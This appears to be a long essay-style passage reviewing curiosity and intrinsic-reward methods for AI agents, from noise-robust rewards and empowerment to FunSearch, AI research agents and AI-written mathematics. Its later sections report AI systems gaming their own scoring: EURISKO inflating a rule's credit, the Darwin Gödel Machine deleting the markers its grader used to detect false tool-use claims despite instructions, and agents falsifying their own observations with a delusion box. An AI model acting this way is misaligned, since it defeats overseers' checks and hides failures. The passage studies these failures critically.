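Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a more ambitious reward, the total fall in the world model's error on everything the agent has ever visited. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history after every training step. But the falls for any one visit add up to something simple. If the error is 6 when the agent visits a place, and later training reduces it to 4, then 3, then 1, the falls add up to 5, which is the error at the visit minus the error at the end. Without discounting, the agent can therefore earn the same total from

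r = (error now) − (error at the end of training)

Nobody knows in advance what the world model's error will be at the end of training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. At each step the program measures the world model's error, trains the model once on what the agent observed, and measures the error on the same observation again. The critic learns to predict this second error from the agent's situation. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate, or zero if the difference is negative.

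Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards are special cases of this. Setting the estimate to zero gives the reward for prediction error. Using the second error instead of the critic's estimate gives a reward for improvement over one training step. The critic helps because it averages over many observations and similar places, while a single measurement varies a lot.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows the agent a picture made of 200 dots. Each cell in the left half has a fixed picture, a shifted copy of its neighbour's. In the right half, each dot is set by a fresh coin toss at every visit. The grid is in effect a large version of rooms 4 and 2 side by side. The table shows the average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs. An error of about 7 means the model has learned nothing.

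| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Random Network Distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Improvement over one training step | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random Network Distillation, given the picture | 6.84 | 1% |
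| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the other half. This supports Bhaskara and Wang's argument that it is easier to learn how predictable something is than to learn to predict it.

The rest of the table shows how much the setting matters. Moving at random beat four of the curiosity rewards, mostly because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count result to time spent on noise, but the random agent spent more time on noise and learned far more. An agent with a simpler critic, which has a separate entry for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 while spending only 32% of its time in the learnable half. Evidently the final error depends on more than avoiding noise.

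They also left out both methods that change the features and disagreement among world models, because they wanted to compare rewards that use a single model. They did not test predicted variance or Learning Progress Monitoring. Their experiment therefore provides good evidence that a learned floor improves on the 1991 rewards in a very clean case, but little evidence about which modern repair is best.

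### How to tell that an agent is distracted

Studies of noise often count the states an agent has visited, which can mislead because the count doesn't show how long the agent stayed in a noisy region. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), for example, reports that its agent covered an entire grid of 256 by 256 cells that included a noisy region, and treats this as a sign that noise did no harm.

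In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), high coverage was a sign that noise had distracted the agent. The noise raised the number of states to 371. An agent using Random Network Distillation visited 91% of them, while an agent trained to reach a particular goal visited 36%. The Random Network Distillation agent also spent two to four times as long in the room with the television. Yet noise reduced its success at the task by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent. An agent can therefore waste a lot of time on noise and still do its task nearly as well, at least when it has plenty of time.

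### People and random monsters

Learning Progress Monitoring was inspired by *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's online experiment, 382 people guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. The monsters belonged to four families, three with food preferences that followed rules of increasing difficulty and one with random preferences. After some practice with each family, people made 250 guesses and could choose which family to guess about each time.

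There was nothing to learn about the random family of monsters. People who were free to do as they liked chose it 23% of the time, about chance, and somewhat favoured the easiest family. But people told to learn as much as possible and to expect a test chose the random family 37% of the time, more than chance and more than any other family.

Ten and colleagues nevertheless found that models of people's choices fit best if they included learning progress as well as the share of correct guesses. These findings are compatible because a low score attracts somebody who wants a challenge, but a lack of progress eventually puts them off. Somebody who guesses right half the time could be facing a coin toss or a rule they haven't found yet, so it is reasonable to keep trying for a while. On average, the people who learned most chose activities of intermediate difficulty.

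Two more studies found that people follow learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), adults stayed longer with a sequence when they were learning more from it. When they switched, they favoured sequences that looked new or from which they expected to learn. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in 102 four-year-olds. The patterns in both studies were noisy but learnable, so neither shows what people do with pure noise.

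Modirshanechi and colleagues tested that more directly in *The curse of optimism* (2022). People searched for rewards in an environment with a large random region that contained none. The random region kept distracting them, especially if they had reason to hope for better rewards than those they had found. Their behaviour looked more like novelty seeking than like seeking information gain. People do seem to monitor their progress, but noisy televisions can still distract them, so a machine that passed the noise test perfectly would be less easily distracted than the people it was modelled on.

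Researchers also disagree about how to calculate progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for counting the size of a change in performance, whether it is a rise or a fall, as OMNI does. But random ups and downs then no longer cancel out. If someone guesses two sets of 20 coin tosses, their scores will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. An agent that used absolute values to compare two such short blocks would mistake that difference for progress.

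### Noise for whom?

An agent can measure only what it fails to predict, yet all these methods treat noise as a property of the environment. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a restricted view can trap an agent just as true randomness can.

For example, suppose a screen shows 20 random dots and one extra dot, which is black whenever an odd number of dots in some secret group of ten are black. The rule is exact, but an agent that has correctly identified nine of the ten still predicts the extra dot no better than chance, because the tenth dot reverses the answer half the time. Since there is no partial progress to reward, a network that learns by small adjustments is likely to treat the extra dot as random. A program that treats each observation as an equation can solve for the group after about 22 observations.

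The same screen is therefore noise to one learner and an easily learned pattern to another. The network's current error and estimated error floor are both 0.25, so every repair in this section leads it to leave the screen.

Pseudo-random generators are the extreme case. They turn a short secret number into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses, although the secret number determines every digit. The best ones are designed so that no practical test can distinguish their output from true randomness. A practical curiosity measure that reliably gave their output a higher reward than real coin tosses would be such a test. So if these generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, no measure that a real agent could compute will separate structure from noise in every case. Information gain for an ideal reasoner would separate them, but only because that reasoner has unlimited computing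 power.

If the world model is too small to learn a pattern, the critic counts the leftover error as part of the floor, and the agent spends its time on things that this model can learn. Bhaskara and Wang present this as an advantage. It is sensible for an agent whose abilities are fixed, because the agent loses nothing by ignoring a pattern it could never find, but it is a worse policy for an agent that might later get a larger model or learn a skill that makes the pattern visible.

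The harder cases are patterns that the agent could learn now if it persisted, because early in learning they give the same signal as noise. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, the predicted variance moves towards the average squared error, whatever the cause of that error. The critic in Curiosity-Critic trains on the error that remains after one training step, not at the end of training, so slow learning also registers as noise. Its estimate of the irreducible error for the learnable cells rose for about 500 steps, although the true value was zero, and fell only as the world model improved.

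Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic corrects itself. If it sets the floor too low for a random cell, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and collects data that raise the estimate. But the opposite mistake doesn't correct itself this way. If the critic sets the floor too high for a learnable cell, the reward drops to zero and the agent stops going there, so it gets no new data to lower the estimate. In their experiment, the agent moved at random 30% of the time and the critic applied what it learned to similar cells, both of which would help correct this mistake. In a large environment, where random moves seldom lead back to an abandoned subject, the agent might never correct it.

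### A test that would settle how much this matters

Almost all of these experiments combine noise with things that are fairly easy to learn. A more informative experiment would add patterns that are hard at first but that the agent is known to be able to learn. Researchers could establish both properties by training the same world model on those patterns alone and recording how long its error stayed flat before it fell. They could then put the patterns in a rich environment with natural sources of noise, such as weather or crowds, and let agents with different rewards choose where to spend their time.

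The test would compare the share of hard patterns that an agent eventually learned with the time it spent on noise. If agents abandoned the hard patterns about as quickly as the noise, today's fixes would mostly reward easy learning. If they learned most of the patterns, or reliably came back to them once they had the necessary skills, the problem would be minor in practice. Repeating the test with larger world models would show whether the problem shrinks as learners improve, or whether agents still give up, only on harder patterns.

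## Does finding new things lead to useful ones?

An agent that ignored noise could still fill its memory with useless facts. Many people hope that curiosity will eventually lead to useful things. It often does in games, but Burda and colleagues suspected that this was because the designers of their 54 environments had put the points where the surprises were. Outside designed environments, nobody has arranged for surprising things to be useful.

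### The code on page 7

Suppose the building in the four-room example also has a locked food store, and its code is the pattern of 20 dots on page 7 in room 3. When the agent gets hungry, room 3 becomes the only room worth visiting. Its contents were the hardest to compress, apart from the coin tosses in room 2.

No measure of novelty or learning responds to this, because each one gives page 7 the same score as the other 49 pages.

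A better formula wouldn't help if it still used only what is on the screens. Suppose somebody resets the lock from the pattern on page 7 to the one on page 8. Page 8 is now worth a meal and page 7 is worth nothing, but the screens haven't changed, so any measure the agent computes from them gives each page the same number as before.

An agent that has found the lock but has no idea of the code would need about half a million attempts on average to open it. If it had memorised the 50 pages and guessed that one of them was the code, it would need about 25. This is the best case for indiscriminate curiosity. An agent rewarded for information gain would have learned the pages before anyone installed the lock. An agent rewarded for compression would have headed for room 4, where most people would have sent it, and might have gone hungry.

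Fifty pages are easy to remember and quick to test, though. The world contains far more facts than any agent could store, and many tests take more work than typing a code. Whether a stock of new things produces useful ones depends a lot on how large the stock is and how much work each test takes.

### Usefulness without a task

Some researchers have tried to define usefulness in general, so that an agent could seek it before knowing what it will have to do. The best-known attempt is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe:

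E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the agent's present state, A is its next action or series of actions, and S′ is the state its sensors register afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits an observer would learn about S′ from knowing A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including at random.

When each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach. Suppose an agent can push a block to any of four places on a bench. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it then picks up a paint gun with four colours, it can produce 16 combinations of place and colour, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The paint gun adds 2 bits even though nobody has specified a use for the painted block.

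If the gun were broken and sprayed a random colour, it would add nothing to the agent's empowerment, because the agent's choice would carry no information about the colour. Unlike prediction error, empowerment therefore does not reward random noise. It can also produce sensible behaviour without a task. In a simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent that maximised empowerment kept a pole balanced on a moving cart, because it could move an upright pole in more ways than a fallen one.

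Empowerment is a reasonable proxy for usefulness when the agent knows nothing about its future tasks. Suppose the next task is to bring about one of 64 equally likely outcomes. An agent that can reach 4 of them has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding, and one that can reach 16 has a 1 in 4 chance. But this depends on the outcomes being equally likely. If the task is always to open the food store, painted blocks don't help. A designer who uses empowerment has in effect specified every possible task and given them all the same weight.

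For the agent outside the food store, empowerment does a little better than the earlier measures. Before the agent sees page 7, any code it types has about a one in a million chance of working, so its choice of code has almost no influence on the door. Once it knows the code, it can open the door or leave it shut, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. But the code to an empty cupboard would also give it 1 bit, and the agent could expect to gain this bit from page 7 only if it already knew what the page was for.

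The answer also depends on whose model of the lock goes into the formula. If the formula uses the lock's true workings, the agent gets 1 bit both before and after seeing page 7, because the right code was always among those it could type. Learning the code then has no value.

Empowerment also has practical limits. An agent with ten actions has ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible and researchers have to approximate. The designer also has to choose how far ahead the agent looks and which differences between outcomes count. If the sensors recorded the block's position to a thousandth of a millimetre, even a dull bench would offer millions of outcomes. Finally, the agent values having options rather than using them, so it might keep the food store full and never eat, unless hunger would eventually limit what it could do.

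### Where a program can keep the score

The strongest evidence that a search can invent things comes from problems for which somebody can write a program that scores any candidate. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), works as follows:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple first solution, also in code, with one function that the system may change.
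2. The system takes a couple of high-scoring versions of that function from its store and shows them to a language model, which writes a new version.
3. The system runs the new version and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. It adds the surviving versions to the store with their scores, and repeats the process.

The store is divided into several groups of programs that develop separately. Periodically, the system empties the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from one of the surviving groups. This keeps some variety in the search, which matters because a score can be deceptive, as it was in the mazes.

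The best-known result concerns cap sets, which the card game *Set* illustrates on a small scale. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and certain triples of cards form a "set". A cap set is a collection that contains no such triple, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians also study versions with more features. For eight features, the largest known cap set had 496 members until FunSearch found one with 512.

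The score was the number of members in the cap set. The researchers wrote the program that computed it, and mathematicians had decided long before that cap sets were worth studying. FunSearch also had a benefit that the score didn't measure. It produces a program that builds the answer, so people can read how it works. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the answers, restricted the search to symmetrical ones, and got a better result.

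AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, uses the same loop but can change whole files of code and work with several scores at once. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve scored the evolved code by the fewest multiplications for which the code found an exact method, and by how reliably the code did so. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

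It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that, according to Google, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Here the scoring program was a simulation of Google's data centres. There is little doubt that this result is useful, because Google had a definite need and a way to check whether a rule met it.

These are inventions by most standards, but a person wrote what would be useful into the scoring program at the first step. The search then found new ways to achieve it. A computer also had to be able to score each attempt quickly. FunSearch, for example, typically went through about a million samples from its language model.

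### Where people have to judge

Nobody has a program that scores research ideas, so Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts to judge them in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 49 researchers in language processing to each write a proposal on one of seven topics, and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. They put all the proposals into a common style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the model had written each one.

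The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the people's ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily have been chance. The comparison probably favored the model a little, since most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot. The model also repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.

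In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After execution, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the people's. The model's lead disappeared, and on many measures the people's ideas scored higher.

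The larger fall is good evidence that the model's ideas achieved less than their apparent novelty suggested. The change in ranking is less certain because the study included only 43 projects. Reviewers also judged only the finished papers, so the study didn't measure whether the results were later used.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out the research as well. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when tables of data differ from those a model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The people who wrote the two papers then graded what the agent wrote.

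| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The authors rejected both papers. The personas paper got its highest mark for originality, so the agent had less trouble doing something new than answering the question. The agents also showed technical skill by reviewing the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments almost without help. The authors found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

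The agents mostly went wrong in deciding what to pursue. They began with ambitious ideas similar to the original authors', tested them on small or artificial data, and gave them up. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model-use budget.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. A third run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which could do much better. For now, the results contrast sharply with AlphaEvolve's, and Kirgis and colleagues make the same contrast when they list AlphaEvolve among the tasks that a program can verify.

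Part of the contrast comes from how long each test takes. If a search for research ideas needed a million attempts, as FunSearch did, and each took a person 100 hours, the search would take 100 million hours, or about 50,000 years of full-time work. A research agent can't be wrong almost every time, as FunSearch could, so it has to choose well among a handful of ideas.

### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics falls between these cases, because a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem matters. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service at the time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds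 of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough.

Checking correctness has gone fairly well but is far from finished. Many of the proofs come with a version for the proof checker Lean. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes an early count of 127 papers with such code. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the figure at about 42% of the main results. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts papers and the other counts main results, and OpenAI had said it would add more Lean proofs over time.

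Readers have to check the proofs that nobody has put into Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also ruined two that relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about the proofs that are not in Lean.

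Lean checks only the statement written in code, so a person still has to confirm that it matches what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. The team found that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

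Importance is harder to judge, though mathematicians could judge it at once for a few results. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a person who did this would get a Fields Medal immediately. He could say so because mathematicians had spent more than a century working out what would follow from such a result, so the model only had to solve a problem already known to be important.

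Gangloff similarly describes recent achievements of this kind as the pursuit of a fixed objective within a relatively fixed set of concepts. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which definitions to write down, and he argues that models don't yet explore in this way.

Many of the other problems are obscure, and some mathematicians suspected that the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, those results would be a much better test of whether a machine can find interesting questions.

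Opinions about the whole release differ widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the release advanced mathematics at all. In September, before the release, 25 leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. Peter Woit argues in the blog post *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solved problems because solving them usually goes along with new understanding, and that OpenAI collected the credit without the understanding.

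This criticism has force, because a proof that nobody can follow gives other mathematicians little to build on. Still, somebody might later extract an idea from such a proof. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, began looking for such ideas within weeks. Xie listed lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that might be reusable from 38 of the 372 families, along with 11 recurring patterns. The judgments of novelty are provisional, and Xie leaves open whether the ideas are valid or whether anyone will reuse them. A later paper, *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), describes mathematicians holding seminars, writing explanations and trying to generalise results, while feeling that something was missing.

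By late November, then, people were mainly studying the manuscripts. An older result suggests how quickly that can change. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gangloff notes that mathematicians have since checked and understood the counterexample, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that it has already inspired further work. That claim comes from the company that produced the result, but others can check it by looking at what the later papers use.

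Usefulness also depends on the user. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It has not released the proof, so outsiders can't yet assess it. Even if the proof is right, many physicists would have little use for it, since the theory already predicts their measurements. It would matter more to mathematicians, because it would settle part of one of their most famous problems. The other part is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

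### Too early, or badly measured?

One explanation for the gap between new and useful is that people can recognise usefulness only in hindsight. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, but in the 1970s it became the basis of widely used codes. Studying theorems about primes for longer in 1940 wouldn't have revealed this use, because the computers and networks that made such codes valuable didn't exist yet.

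Gangloff's finding that a definition's value becomes clear mainly through its later use fits this explanation. If the explanation is generally right, better measures won't help much. Agents would have to keep many varied discoveries and return to them when a need arose.

The other explanation is that the conditions that determine whether an idea is useful already exist, and today's measures don't take them into account. Si and colleagues' results fit this explanation better. The weaknesses of the model's ideas became visible after 100 hours of work, and a judge would not have had to foresee any change in the world to spot them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received many of the relevant objections while they were still drafting. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviews raised many of the points that human experts later made. Across 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended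 acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed a better experiment.

This might mean that models can already judge research better than they can do it, in which case their judgments could guide a search. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers could test this by giving the same AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and checking whether the strong ones score higher.

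The second explanation seems to fit the failures measured so far better, mostly because those studies lasted days or months and couldn't have detected uses that take decades to appear. The first may well account for more of what people value about basic research. The evidence there is mainly famous examples, which are a biased sample because people don't write histories of theorems that never became useful.

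To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask experts and language models to rank the same ideas as proposals, after a week's pilot, when finished, and a few years later, then compare each ranking with how much people eventually used the results. If a pilot and a better judge made the early rankings much more accurate, the problem was poor proxies. If the best-informed judges still did little better than chance until the uses appeared, the information they needed did not exist yet.

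Such a study has to account for attention, because people use results they have heard of, and ranking an idea highly can therefore increase its use. Experts also disagree about finished work. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In those experiments, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A useful study would therefore need many judges for each idea and some control over which ideas people hear about.

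OpenAI's release offers an unusual chance to do this, because hundreds of results appeared on the same day and the company has promised to pay for workshops on the major ones. If the organisers also chose some families of results at random and had people write clear explanations of them, they could see how often mathematicians later used results no one had picked out as important. A few valuable results among them would show little, but if the randomly chosen families proved nearly as valuable as the ones experts had chosen, it would be hard to argue that any person or machine had known in advance what was worth finding.

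## What happens when the measure is maximised without limit?

So far the agent has mostly had to find its discoveries in a world somebody else made. An agent that can also build things could instead build whatever raises its score fastest.

### A machine for making progress

In October 2009, at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of artificial intelligence, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind science, art and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). According to the reference entry *unforeseen maximum*, he also proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because he expected it to make the AI do science and create art.

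Eliezer Yudkowsky objected during the questions. His own account is in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in 2016 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He agreed that science helps people compress what they observe, but said that a different activity would score much higher. The agent could build a device that works like this:

1. The device picks a random key, say 256 bits long, and keeps it hidden.
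2. It uses the key to encrypt a million 1s and shows the agent the result, which looks like coin tosses. The agent has to store all million bits.
3. It reveals the key. The agent can now replace the million bits with the key and an instruction to encrypt a row of 1s.
4. It picks a new key and starts again.

Each cycle saves 1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits, ignoring the short instruction and the encryption program, which the agent has to store only once. That is about a thousand times the agent's reward for discovering the rule in room 4. Encrypting ten million 1s with a key of the same length would give about ten times as much. The agent may already know that the hidden text is a row of 1s, but it can't use this to shorten the stream until it has the key. The agent learns only the key from each cycle, and its own machine generated that number at random.

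Information gain is harder to exploit this way. An ideal reasoner would gain only 256 bits per cycle, because the key is the only thing it doesn't know. But the agent could still keep getting reward forever for learning random numbers, and it could get more by using longer keys.

Yudkowsky's broader point was that people check a proposed goal by thinking of a few things that would score well, seeing that they like them, and assuming that the highest-scoring option is similar. The agent searches a larger set of options. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that people tend to miss the strange options because they search for plans they find attractive, and encrypting rows of 1s is much less attractive than doing physics.

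### What Schmidhuber could reply

Neither account of the exchange gives Schmidhuber's answer, and both take Yudkowsky's side. His earlier paper does contain several possible replies.

The best one is that Schmidhuber designed the measure mainly to help with other goals. *Driven by Compression Progress* says the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that somebody gives them. It recommends building in curiosity because rewards for those problems may be rare and an agent with limited computing power can't practically discover the value of curiosity from scratch. The paper openly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with such problems, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

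This is a good reason not to judge the measure as a complete goal, but a combined goal is still vulnerable to the device. Even if a designer multiplies compression progress by 0.001, each cycle adds about 1,000 to the reward, so an agent would have little reason to stop for a task worth 10. The designer could cap the total bonus, but an agent that reached the cap would have no further drive to explore.

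The measure compares the old and new compressors on the same data, but this doesn't rule out the encryption device, because the agent can describe the same million bits more briefly once it has the key.

A designer might exclude the device by counting only data that the agent did not produce itself, but this would also exclude most of the creative work that Schmidhuber hoped to explain. Scientists produce data by running experiments, and he explicitly wants his measure to reward this. He describes curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data, and says he found it extremely rewarding to work out the simple geometry behind his own drawings after hundreds of failed attempts. To allow experiments but exclude the device, the designer would have to specify what makes an experiment worthwhile.

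### Charging for computing time

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, who imagined a pseudo-random generator that turns a secret seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. An agent that first stores the sequence and then reads the seed makes enormous compression progress, but most people would find this very uninteresting.

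Looks pointed out that the objection depends on which descriptions the agent can use and whether it counts their running time. If it counts only their length and can use any program from a very broad class, it can store a short piece of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that piece. Learning the seed then saves nothing, because the agent already has a short description without it.

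An agent could also add the logarithm of the running time to the length, as one of Schmidhuber's versions does. In Rayhawk's example, trying every seed takes roughly n times as long as producing the sequence, so the seed saves only about log₂ n bits. If n is 20, that is about 4 bits for a sequence about a million bits long.

The same method gives a different result for Yudkowsky's device because its key is long compared with the logarithm of the stream's length. The table assumes that trying every key is the fastest way to break the encryption, and it ignores the length of the programs.

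| What the agent counts | Bits before it has the key | Bits after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of descriptions it can find and run in practice | 1,000,000 | 256 | 999,744 |
| Length of any description, however slow | about 256 | 256 | about 0 |
| Length of any description, plus the logarithm of its running time | about 520 | about 276 | about 244 |

In the last row, the agent's total is 256 bits for the stored part of the encrypted stream plus about 264 for the time taken to search through 2²⁵⁶ keys. With the key, the total is 256 bits plus about 20 for the time taken to produce a million bits. Counting time therefore greatly reduces the reward but does not remove it. The agent could also use a longer key. With a key of 500,000 bits, the same calculation gives a saving of roughly half a million bits.

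Another problem with the last two rows is that the agent would get credit for a description it could never run, because no physical computer could try 2²⁵⁶ keys. Looks acknowledges that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited resources, which are the agents the trick works on.

Looks therefore suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Random-looking sequences would get a weight of zero, while books and pictures of human faces would get a positive weight. This is probably closer to how people's interests work, but somebody has to choose the weights, which brings back the problem of saying what is interesting. The weights would also have to depend on more than the appearance of the data. Otherwise an agent could encrypt pictures of faces instead of rows of 1s, and reveal those to itself.

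### The rule that took the credit

An agent doesn't need to be very intelligent to exploit its own measure of success. In the early 1980s, Lenat's program EURISKO, the successor to AM, developed new rules of thumb and gave each one a score for its worth. The score of one of the first new rules quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched the rule closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

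This was hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't modify it. EURISKO also wrote a rule to delete all machine-written rules because they were terrible, but fortunately this rule was one of the first it deleted.

EURISKO also exploited other people's rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of a war game called *Traveller TCS*. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, which experienced players had mocked, won the tournament.

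The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet mostly of very fast ships with no armour. MIRI warns of a related pattern, in which designers forbid one bad plan and the agent moves to the closest plan that the new rule allows.

Lenat didn't mind the loopholes, because he wanted to win the tournament. He even thought the unrealistic rules helped, since human players had designed their fleets as if for real battles and hadn't explored strange designs. Searching where people haven't looked is also one of the main ways to invent something. The same search could just as easily have found a useful design if the game had modelled real ships better.

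A recent program exploited its scoring much as the earlier one did with the list of discoverers. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of software agents, they asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect tool use, despite instructions not to change them. The agents still made the false claims, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. These cases are strong evidence that a search will exploit a flaw in its own scoring when it can. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because people are more likely to report striking failures than uneventful runs.

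### An agent that can falsify what it sees

The encryption device gives the agent real data, but an agent could go further and change what its own sensors report. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that replaces the true observation with any other the agent chooses. They asked what four ideal agents with unlimited computing power would do with the box.

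| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Shows itself the highest possible reward at every step |
| A goal defined by what it observes | Shows itself observations in which it has reached the goal |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself a sequence that it can predict perfectly |
| Knowledge | Does not consistently use the box |

For the reward seeker, suppose the greatest reward at each step is 1, P is the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ is the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the highest reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

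P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The knowledge seeker has less reason to do this. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed it as an agent that explores its world without a teacher, seeking observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. If it writes the program for the box, it already knows what the box will show, so the result rules out very little, just as someone who forges a newspaper learns no news by reading it.

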